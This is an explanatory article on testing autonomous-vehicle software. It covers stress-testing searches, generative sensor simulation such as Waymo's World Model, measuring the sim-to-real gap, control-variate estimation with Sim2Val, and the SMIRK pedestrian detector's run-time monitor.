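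The difference is easy to overlook because a search also produces a percentage. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs. A simple driver model from the research literature crashed in 40.1% of runs, which suggests that a company may learn little about its own software from academic test results.

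Warner and colleagues then tried two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the noise and earns a higher reward for crashes caused by more probable noise. This method caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method trains a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce noise that leads to close approaches. It caused a crash in 3.1% of 300 runs.

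Neither percentage is a crash rate, and the method with the lower percentage may well be more informative. The agent found one pattern of noise and repeated it, which researchers call mode collapse, and its crashes required far more improbable noise than the diffusion model's. The diffusion model's nine crashes were also more varied. In four, the truck could no longer have stopped in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also extracted typical noise patterns from the agent's crashes and used them to reproduce failures in similar scenarios, which helps engineers find the cause.

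Warner and colleagues assumed a noise level rather than measuring the truck's sensors. The noise grows with distance, and its standard deviation along the road is two meters at a distance of 50 meters. They treated this level as an upper limit, so a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument accounts for the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model draws new noise at every time step, so an error of two meters in the same direction for two seconds is extremely improbable in the simulation. A real sensor that mistakes a trailer's edge for its center could easily produce one. As with the missing sun in the braking example, the simulation underestimates how likely persistent errors are.

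Bayesian optimization, another common search method, fits a statistical model to the runs so far to predict how dangerous each untested scenario is and how uncertain that prediction is. The next run tests a scenario that looks dangerous or about which little is known. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested a motion planner on a two-lane highway with three variables, the speeds of two cars and the distance between them. A complete grid of 1,331 runs contained two kinds of failure, and Bayesian optimization typically found an example of each in fewer than 100 runs. The paper also compared the method with a 19,800-run grid over six variables.

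Running the complete grid is a weak baseline, though. Each kind of failure made up about 4% of the smaller grid, so picking scenarios from it at random would have found both after about 37 runs on average. When the search was set to concentrate on scenarios that already looked dangerous, it missed one kind of failure in five of ten repetitions. Awasthi and colleagues could tell that one was missing because they had already run the whole grid, and they stopped each search once it had found both kinds. A developer who uses the method to avoid running a grid doesn't know how many kinds there are.

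The method also yields no probabilities. In the six-variable grid, 35% of the scenarios failed, but the grid contained icy roads and storm-force wind as often as good conditions. This figure needs reweighting to match real traffic before it can serve as a failure rate, as does the result from a test set that is half day and half night. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticizes work that reports failure rates without any statistical indication that they reflect real-world outcomes.

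Searches of this kind are still useful for estimating a rate. Arief and colleagues recommend using the dangerous examples found this way to build a sampling distribution. A search can also reveal that an estimate is too low. If it finds a crash on a wet road without glare, the tester in the earlier example knows that the glare-only figure is incomplete and can work out how often such roads occur before running the test again.

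## Waymo's World Model: testing on generated sensor data

Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the detector in their simulation with a statistical model of its errors. The alternative is to keep the detector and simulate the sensor data it receives, so that any errors come from the car's real software. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February 2026. It generates camera images and lidar data for situations that Waymo's cars may never have encountered, including a tornado and an elephant.

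A world model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a scene continues. In a closed-loop test, the model generates a moment of sensor data, the driving software uses the data to decide whether to steer or brake, and the model uses that decision to generate the next moment.

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. According to Waymo, most driving simulators of this type are trained only on a company's own road recordings, which limits them to what its cars have encountered. After further training, the model generates images together with lidar data in the format of Waymo's sensors.

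Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can rearrange the scene by moving road users or changing the traffic lights or road layout. Finally, they can describe a time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data.

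### What Waymo showed and what it claimed

Waymo published short clips of generated drives. The scenes include the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a truck blocking the road, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Two interactive displays show lidar data, one of an elephant and one of a city street.

Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic, even when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, and claims that the system creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". The clips look convincing, but a perception network can react to textures and sensor noise that people don't notice. To support a safety claim, Waymo would have to show that its networks make the same errors on generated data as on real data from the same place. The announcement doesn't include this comparison. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving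 scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations.

The generated lidar data are harder to judge than the images. Ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the model presumably learned what lidar data look like from Waymo's own drives. It has to extrapolate from the cars, walls and people that the sensors have recorded to generate lidar data for an elephant, and a viewer can't tell by eye whether the reflections are right.

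### Four ways to simulate a sensor

The simplest method is to replay a log, the recorded sensor data of a real drive, through new software. The data are real, but they don't change when the new software drives differently. If it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the images still show the pedestrian approaching at the old speed. Zhong and colleagues note that such simulations quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves its original path.

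A game engine such as CARLA calculates each image from three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people. The tester can vary anything that someone has modeled and gets exact labels automatically, because the program already has every object's position. In *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, a 2024 doctoral thesis written with the supplier ZF, Bernhard tested a pedestrian detector this way, varying the weather, the time of day, and the pedestrian's appearance and movement. But the images lack anything that nobody modeled. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) mentioned materials and reflections as typical problems. A simulator that is good enough for testing a car's planning software may therefore be unsuitable for testing its perception.

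Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene. One technique, Gaussian splatting, fills the scene with many small, colored, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The software can then draw the scene from a slightly different position. An older technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), queries a neural network many times for each pixel. *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes NeRF as almost impractical for hundreds of driving scenes. Both techniques are limited by the recording, which contains no information about the far side of a parked van. Waymo criticizes Gaussian splatting because, without such information, the image breaks down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one.

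A generative model fills such gaps with whatever its training makes plausible. This allows the most variation, but the result may be wrong without looking wrong. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models and lists objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift, and identical actions that have different consequences at different times. It attributes these faults to the models sampling what usually comes next in a video rather than calculating motion from physical laws. Google announced a newer model, Genie 4, in October 2026 and acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

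| Method | What the tester can vary | What limits realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Only the software under test | The scene doesn't react to the car | Recording the drive |
| Game engine | Everything that someone has modeled | Missing objects, materials and sensor effects | Building the models by hand |
| Neural reconstruction | The car's path and some objects, within limits | Parts of the scene the sensors never saw | A recording and a separate fit for each scene |
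| Generative model | Almost anything, including weather and rare events | Plausible inventions, drift and unreliable physics | Training, and computing long scenes |

Waymo says that longer scenes are harder to compute while keeping quality stable. It says a more efficient version of its model dramatically reduces the computation, but it doesn't say by how much.

Developers also combine the methods. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives as CARLA scenes and renders them with Gaussian splatting. In one urban scenario, these images brought a camera-based driving model's behavior closer to its behavior on the real road than CARLA's standard images did. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a system that generates only the sensor data and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. This division seems sensible for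 testing brakes. If a generated world lets a car stop in ten meters when it would really need twelve, the test could wrongly show the car avoiding a pedestrian. *VehDyn* (2026) finds that the accuracy of vehicle dynamics in driving world models remains largely unmeasured.

### How to measure the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the same situation on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A simulation that is easier than reality gives false confidence by hiding real failures, while one that produces failures that don't happen on the road wastes engineers' time on false alarms.

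To measure either error, a tester can record a real scene, build the same scene in the simulator and run the same detector on both. The tester then compares the detector's errors scene by scene, because similar averages can hide large differences. Comparing how the real and simulated images look is easier, but it doesn't measure either error.

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 real scenes and in 50 of the 1,000 matching simulated ones. If the real and simulated misses were independent, the detector would miss the pedestrian in both versions of only two or three scenes. The real and simulated results would still agree in about 90% of scenes, because the detector usually finds the pedestrian in both. The informative measures are the share of real misses that also occur in simulation, which is low when simulation gives false confidence, and the share of simulated misses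 that also occur in reality, which is low when simulation raises false alarms.

Both figures depend on the number of misses, not the number of scenes. If the simulator reproduced 45 of the 50 real misses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. A good detector produces fewer misses in the same number of scenes, which makes the simulator harder to validate.

The last step is to compare whether the whole car passes or fails in simulation and on the road. Suppose the detector needs 0.4 seconds to recognize a pedestrian in reality and 0.9 seconds in simulation. The car in the first section, traveling at 50 kilometers per hour with the pedestrian 30 meters ahead, has 1.3 seconds to decide, so it stops in time either way. If she steps out 22 meters ahead, the car has about 0.7 seconds, so it stops in time on the road but hits her in simulation. The perception gap changes the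 result only in the second test, so a developer has to measure agreement near the point where the car only just passes.

Few studies go that far. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 peer-reviewed studies on measuring or reducing the gap. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, while 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only eight reported pass or fail results or how often a driver had to take over. The survey leaves out unpublished industrial work, so companies may do better than the published studies.

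### One pedestrian in two simulators

Even two professional simulators can give different results for the same test. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian warning system from industry in two commercial products, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, and varied only five parameters: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

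A search algorithm looked for dangerous encounters in each simulator. It ran 40 times for 150 minutes and kept ten scenarios per run, which gave 400 scenarios from each simulator. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. (A "safe" scenario could still end in a collision, because the system only warns the driver and doesn't brake.) They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

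| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

The verdicts agreed for 94% of the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those found in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and 45 because the system detected the pedestrian. Differences in how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian therefore mattered more than differences in the camera images. The only consistent diagnosis was that the system failed in every scenario in which the car drove at 72 kilometers per hour or more.

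The search probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it selects scenarios that are extreme in one particular simulator and may depend on its quirks. The result is still relevant to developers, because they search in the same way. It doesn't show which simulator is closer to reality, since Borg and colleagues ran no road tests. They recommend using more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping, where two simulators together predicted failures better than either alone. But the reference in that experiment was a digital twin, which is itself a simulation, and two simulators can be wrong in the same way.

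In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same scenarios in three other ways. The first was pure simulation. In the second, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, they inserted simulated objects into the real car's sensor data. Over hundreds of tests, errors in the sensor data changed the car's behavior more than errors in its simulated motion, and mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. This appears to conflict with the result of Borg and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons and neither setup resembles a full-size car in traffic, so a developer has to check both sensing and motion.

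### Judging by a generated world

Tests of generative simulation often don't measure whether it is valid for safety testing. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a video model to make CARLA scenes look more realistic and then trained perception networks on them. On real street images, a standard detection score rose from 35.1 to 40.6, and a score for labeling every pixel rose from 32.4 to 40.8. The generated images are better for training, but training can succeed with images that are only varied and roughly right, while test images have to make the detector fail where it would fail on the road.

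A robotics experiment in *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) comes closer to the question. It tested four versions of a robot's control software, from the beginning of training to the end, in five world models. The robot had to open or close a drawer, and people judged from the last generated image whether it had succeeded. Each version made 36 attempts in each world model. The results for the best of the five world models were as follows.

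| Control software | Success in the generated world | Success with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Second version | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Third version | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| End of training | 69.4% | 87.1% |

The generated world ranked the four versions correctly, which would help a developer choose between them. But the useless version succeeded five times in it, and the best version appeared more than twice as likely to fail as it really was. The average error, calculated task by task, was 15.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 to 42.1 points for the other four world models. An error of 15.1 points is too large to support any claim about a braking system that should fail once in 10,000 encounters. The real results also came from separate trials, so it is impossible to tell whether the robot failed in the same situations.

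Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a generative simulator needs its own validation before anyone counts its verdicts as evidence. They propose five levels:

- The generated world looks plausible.
- It responds to the car's actions, and differently to different ones.
- The developer states the conditions and the length of time for which it is valid, and it refuses to simulate anything else.
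- Testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
- Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality.

The first level doesn't guarantee the second. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better visual quality followed the car's actions less well. Waymo's clips illustrate the first level and some of the second, but its announcement contains no evidence for the last three.

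The second level is especially difficult near a crash. World models learn from recorded driving, usually by competent humans, which contains few examples of a car that keeps going when it should brake. The model therefore has to extrapolate what happens next in the situations that matter most in a safety test.

On ordinary roads, a developer can measure the sim-to-real gap of a generative model by giving it the first seconds of a real drive and the car's actual actions, letting it generate the rest, and comparing the detector's errors on the generated and recorded data. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because no recording exists of the futures the model invents, but that is too strong for ordinary roads. The comparison does work only for the recorded actions, and success on ordinary streets is weak evidence of how realistic the model's data would be in a tornado.

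### A generated elephant has no frequency

Even a perfectly realistic simulation of a rare event does not yield a failure rate. As with the stationary objects in the emergency-brake section, the rate is the frequency of the event multiplied by the probability of failure when it occurs, and a generative model can help estimate only the second. Suppose engineers generate 200 flooded roads, the hazard behind a Waymo recall in 2026, and the car drives into the water on ten of them, or 5%. That means one failure in 2 million miles if cars meet a flooded road once in 100,000 miles, but one in 200 million if they meet one once in 10 million. The engineers can't determine from the simulation which figure is right, because they chose how many floods it contained.

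Letting the model choose the events wouldn't help, because it learns how common they are from its training videos, and people are more likely to film a tornado than drizzle. Importance sampling can't correct for this unless the tester knows how probable each simulated drive is in real traffic. With a game engine, the tester sets the speeds and distances and can look up how often they occur, but a generated video usually doesn't come with those values. Of 163 world models and related systems that Wang and colleagues examined, only six let a user query the state or physical properties of objects while the simulation runs. With the others, measuring how close the car came to a pedestrian may require another perception system, which has its own errors.

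The 5% also depends on which floods the model generates. If most of them are deep and obvious, while real cars mostly meet shallow water at night, the figure is wrong even if every image is realistic. Engineers would have to use weather records or fleet data to weight the results by depth and light, as with the day and night images.

Generated events are useful for finding faults even when we don't know how often they occur in real driving. If a single credible video shows the car driving into a flood, engineers can fix the fault and run the same scene again on the new software. In ISO 21448's terms, this can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

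### Ten billion simulated miles

In its announcement, Waymo reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues cited a company figure of more than 15 billion simulated miles.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects such figures as proof of safety. In October 2026 he gave an interview to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which 肖 (2026) published as *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with the Turing Award winner Sifakis"). Asked about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he said the argument made no technical sense. In his view, simulated miles mean something only if the company links them to real miles and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. He sees a deeper gap in the criteria for deciding when tests have covered the dangerous cases,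 which engineers have established for conventional software but not for self-driving cars.

By the failure-free formula, ten billion real miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about a thirty-sixth of the American rate in 2013. But if the cars misjudged low sun in a way that killed one person every 50 million miles, and the simulator didn't reproduce the glare, the simulated record would still be perfect, however many miles it covered. The real death rate would be nearly twice that of human drivers.

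Sifakis's first demand, a link to real driving, is therefore well founded. His second is less convincing as a way to estimate a failure rate, because full coverage still leaves the remaining risk unknown, as Zhao and colleagues argue. He also has an interest in the subject, since in June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI center of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The company intends to start by comparing simulated and real tests for one task, picking up and dropping off passengers.

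Waymo argues that some events are almost impossible to record in large numbers, and that its cars should master them before they meet them on the road. Simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene exactly, which matters most after a software update. These are good reasons to use simulation to find faults and compare software versions, but weaker reasons to cite simulated miles as a safety record. A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate also needs real drives, and can use pairs of real and simulated drives to correct the simulated results.

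### What regulators ask of a simulation

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that it is credible, based on five properties. Capability covers what the simulation can represent and the risks of using it. Accuracy is how closely it reproduces real measurements, and correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound. Usability covers the training and experience of the people who run it. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the driving system and its ODD. United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving use the same five properties.

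China has a new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. According to 肖, the authorities published it in August 2026 and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sifakis says China writes rules and tests for compliance, while in the United States manufacturers mostly publish their own statistics and there is no clear rule for how to prove safety. He expects the Chinese approach to slow development at first but to be an advantage in the long run.

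Credibility rules of this kind fit a game engine better than a generative model. An engineer can check a game engine's camera lens model separately against measurements of a real lens, but a world model has no separate lens, road or brake model to check because one network produces them all together. Oefinger and colleagues found no established credibility procedure adapted to world models. They add that the most recent document from a standards body mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

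The accuracy requirement is the hardest to meet for rare events because it requires real measurements for comparison. Developers could stage some of these events, for example by flooding a test track or placing an elephant-sized dummy on it. They could then record the scene with the car's own cameras and lidar and check whether the perception network responds the same way to the recording and the generated version.

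## Sim2Val: combining a few real drives with many simulated ones

A developer who has recorded some real drives and simulated the same scenes can use the simulations to make the real results more precise, even if the simulator is wrong. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. In its main experiment, 138 real drives through intersections and 781 simulated ones gave an estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle that was as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given. The method works well for averages like this, but much less well for rare failures.

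### Correcting for an unlucky sample

Suppose the 138 real drives took place in lighter traffic than usual. The car would seem to keep a larger distance than it normally does, and the developer could not tell this from the real results alone. The developer can check by simulating the same 138 scenes and several hundred others from the same kind of road. If the simulated distance averages 11 meters in the 138 scenes and 10 meters in the others, the 138 scenes probably had unusually light traffic, and the developer should adjust the real average downward.

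The simulated distance serves here as a control variate, a cheap measurement that correlates with the one of interest and reduces its statistical error. In symbols:

**estimate = average of F − β × (average of G − average of G′)**

F is the result of a real drive, G is the simulated result for the same scene, and G′ is the simulated result for an extra scene with no matching real drive. The coefficient β sets how much of the difference between the average G and the average G′ to subtract from the average F. If the averages are 10.6 meters for F, 11 meters for G and 10 meters for G′, and β is 0.85, the estimate is 10.6 − 0.85 × (11 − 10) = 9.75 meters.

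### How much the simulations save

Let n be the number of pairs and k the number of extra simulations. If all scenes are independent, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

Var(estimate) = (1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β × Cov(F, G) + β² × Var(G)] + (1/k) × β² × Var(G)

The covariance, Cov(F, G), measures how strongly real and simulated results vary together. Increasing β removes more of this shared variation but adds more noise from the simulations. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best compromise:

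β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

Putting this back into the first equation, and writing ρ for the correlation between F and G, gives

**Var(estimate) = Var(F)/n × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²]**

which is the same as Var(F) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + k)]. Only the real drives average out the variation that the simulator fails to predict, while all n + k scenes average out the rest. For 138 real drives, the formula gives the precision of the following numbers of real drives without simulation:

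| Correlation | 138 extra simulations | 781 extra simulations | Unlimited extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 175 | 184 |
| 0.9 | 232 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.995 | 273 | 870 | about 13,800 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation is worth only 46 more real drives. The best mix also depends on cost. If a real drive costs a hundred times as much as a simulated one, the formula gives a best ratio of about 21 simulated scenes per real drive at a correlation of 0.9 and about six at 0.5.

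Even with a perfect simulator, the equivalent number of drives can't exceed n + k, the number of different scenes. This limit matters for neural reconstruction, which needs a recording of every scene. The 138 and 781 scenes total 919, more than the 807 real drives they replace. The method therefore saves road testing only if the extra recordings already exist, for instance from human drivers or tests of earlier software.

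### The driving experiment

Luo and colleagues used recordings from road tests of a driving system that learned to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. They selected 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, and rebuilt each scene by neural reconstruction. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the same driving software control the car for eight seconds. They produced an extra 781 simulations for intersections and 423 for curvy roads. NVIDIA, the chip company where most of the researchers work, says the simulator was its AlpaSim, which it has since released as open-source software.

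The two metrics were the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average deviation from the lane center. For both, the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9.

| Episodes and metric | Average from real drives alone | Average corrected with simulation | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of real drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, closest distance | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% | 807 |
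| Curvy roads, closest distance | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% | 246 |
| Intersections, distance from lane center | 0.707 | 0.692 | 81.7% | 754 |
| Curvy roads, distance from lane center | 0.638 | 0.665 | 74.3% | 292 |

(The distances are presumably in meters. The last row is doubtful, because the variances printed in the paper, 0.0038 and 0.0003, would mean a reduction of 92%.)

The figure of 807 episodes in the first result is calculated from the reduction in variance, since 138 / (1 − 0.829) = 807. Nobody drove that many episodes to check it. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 for this metric, for which the formula gives 870. Rounding in the correlation could change that by only about five, so it doesn't explain the difference.

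The difference probably arises because the formula assumes that simulated results vary equally in the paired and extra scenes, while Luo and colleagues calculated the variance from the scatter they measured in each set (described in an appendix). The published figures fit if the variance among the 781 extra results was about 10% larger than among the 138 paired ones, which could easily happen by chance. The scatter of the extra simulations accounts for about four fifths of the remaining variance, so more simulations would have improved the estimate further. Under the formula's assumptions, 100 more simulations would have reduced the variance more than three quarters as much as 100 more real drives with matching simulations.

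NVIDIA advertises a reduction in variance of up to 83%. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval becomes up to 59% narrower.

### Why a biased simulator can still help

If the simulator makes every distance three meters too long, both simulated averages rise by three meters and their difference stays the same. For any fixed β, the correction averages zero over many repetitions, so the estimate stays centered on the real value. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise without shifting it, but only under certain conditions.

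The real drives have to be representative because they are the only evidence about the road. The extra simulated scenes must come from the same mixture of situations as the real drives. If the developer picks busy intersections for the extra simulations and this shortens their average distance by two meters, a β of 0.85 wrongly lowers the estimate by 1.7 meters. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favors interesting or safety-critical scenes.

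The simulator must also work equally well on paired and extra scenes. Suppose the pairs come from drives by the current software and the extra scenes from human drivers. In the pairs, the simulated car stays close to the recorded path, where the reconstruction is good. In the extra scenes, it leaves that path more often, so the images it receives are worse. G and G′ then differ for a reason unrelated to traffic, and the correction carries that difference into the estimate. Comparing the two simulated averages is a partial check for this problem. In the experiment, the correction at intersections was 0.98, about the size expected from chance.

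Finally, the developer has to choose β without distorting the result. Luo and colleagues fitted β to the same pairs they used for the estimate. This introduces a bias, which they describe as small compared with the random error. They suggest fitting β on separate data if the bias matters.

### Prediction-powered inference and the cost of fitting

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method that combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. The original version sets β to 1, so it adds the average error found in the pairs to the average prediction. If real and simulated results vary equally, this helps only when their correlation is above 0.5, because below that the difference F − G varies more than F. A later version, PPI++, fits β to the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that PPI++ amounts to a control variate and that survey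 statisticians have long used an equivalent estimator.

The formula for the variance suggests that the correction can never do harm, because β would be zero for a useless simulator. But a developer has to estimate β, and Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. For normally distributed results and unlimited predictions, the correlation must exceed

1 / √(n − 2)

or the fitted correction makes the estimate worse. The minimum is about 0.09 for 138 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

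Another experiment by Luo and colleagues came close to this limit. They measured how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed in 200 paired trials, and found a correlation of only 0.07 between reality and simulation, so the correction reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but that figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. Judging by the published variances, the actual saving was about 6%.

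Confidence intervals can also be misleading when β is fitted to the same data used to compute them. Mani and colleagues tested such intervals on protein data, with 20 labeled examples and a correlation of 0.81. The intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. Cross-fitting fixes this by splitting the data in two, using each half to fit β for the other, and averaging the results.

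Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, make a similar criticism of Sim2Val itself: with few pairs, the estimated variance may be too low, so the interval has no guaranteed confidence level. When they treated one simulator setting as real and another as the simulation, Sim2Val's intervals sometimes contained the true value less often as they added simulations. (Their "true" value came from only 400 trials, so this test was itself imprecise.)

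SureSim uses prediction-powered inference with intervals that are valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known limits. It was tested on a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 real trials in each experiment. It saved over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59 and none at −0.05. Much of the apparent saving from the control-variate formula disappears when the confidence level has to hold for a small sample. At a correlation of 0.72, the formula gives the precision of about 115 real trials, while SureSim's interval was about as narrow as one from 80.

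### Driving results from 2026

Sim2Val requires a matching simulation for every real drive. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a neural network to predict the result from features of the scene and using its prediction as the control variate. The training data may come from another country, an older version of the software or a different simulator, because prediction errors cancel in the same way as the simulator's bias. The scenes used in the estimate itself must still come from the conditions of use.

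Sim2Val tested this on driving software trained on American recordings and evaluated on German ones. The metric was the distance between the car's planned position three seconds ahead and its recorded position at that time. A model trained on American test results predicted this error for 86,848 extra German scenes, which reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20%. With that many extra scenes, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.4 between predicted and actual errors.

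A second test used results from five earlier versions of the software to help evaluate a sixth, which had 200 test results and 257 extra scenes. The variance fell by 38.4%, so the 200 results were worth about 325. With so few extra scenes, even perfect predictions could have reduced the variance by only 56%. The learned predictions helped, but the software didn't drive a real car in either test. The first test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the second used simulation in place of real drives.

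### Rare failures and missing crashes

The correlation of 0.995 applies to the distance between vehicles, which depends largely on traffic. AlpaSim can replay the road users from the recording, so if the nearest vehicle was 40 meters away on the road, it will probably be about as far away in the simulation, even if the perception network makes different mistakes. Luo, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 for whether a car came within one second of a collision, even between two kinds of simulation.

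Suppose the network loses a pedestrian for a dangerously long time in 1% of real episodes and also in 1% of simulated ones. If half of the real failures recur in the matching simulations, the correlation is about 0.5, and unlimited simulation reduces the variance by about a quarter. If only a tenth recur, the correlation is 0.09 and the reduction is less than 1%. A correlation of 0.995 would require almost every real failure to recur.

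Average distance is also a poor measure of safety. If one episode in 10,000 ended at zero meters instead of ten, the average would fall by only a millimeter. Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that validating an average is only one part of validating a car, and that rare extremes and known failure modes need separate tests.

A further problem is that a small real sample probably contains no crashes. If all 138 values of F are zero, the fitted β is zero, and the method estimates a crash rate of zero with a standard error of zero. If the developer sets β to 1 and the paired simulations contain no crashes either, the estimate is the simulator's own crash rate. But if the simulator failed to reproduce a kind of crash that happens in 1% of real episodes, a sample of 138 real episodes would still have a 25% chance of containing no such crash.

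To show at 95% confidence that crashes missing from the simulation happen in fewer than one in a million episodes, a developer needs about three million pairs of real and simulated episodes with no such crash. Testing the crash rate directly takes the same number of real episodes, so the method saves no real driving if the developer has to rule out these missing crashes.

Importance sampling would produce more informative pairs. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) already combined it with control variates, but those control variates come from the sampling probabilities and contain no information about the sim-to-real gap.

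For learned perception, the method would be better used to measure something that happens in every relevant episode, such as the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian. A few hundred pairs of matching real and simulated episodes would show whether simulation predicts that distance well enough to reduce the number of real drives needed. Estimating a crash rate from detection distances would require a separate argument, for example from extreme value analysis.

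## SMIRK: a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar images

The methods so far estimate how often perception fails. A run-time monitor is meant to detect a failure while the car is driving, so that the car can ignore the wrong result or slow down. With a good monitor, the car can meet its safety target even if the perception network fails more often. But the developer then has to show how good the monitor is, which requires failures to test it on.

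SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system with such a monitor. It comes from a Swedish research project with industry partners and runs only in Pro-SiVIC, one of the two simulators in the earlier comparison of pedestrian warning tests. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. They also released the code and 185 gigabytes of image data, so outsiders can check the monitor's benefits and drawbacks.

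### From radar signal to brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and its software calculates the time to collision. If that time is below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small, later version of the YOLO detector. If the network finds a pedestrian, the monitor checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data, and simple rules discard impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes both checks.

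The monitor can therefore cancel braking but never start it, so it cannot help when the network misses a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose this design after a hazard analysis, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do nothing about emergency braking for no reason. For the same reason, their requirements are much stricter for false detections (at most one per 1,000 images within 80 meters) than for misses (up to 7% within 50 meters).

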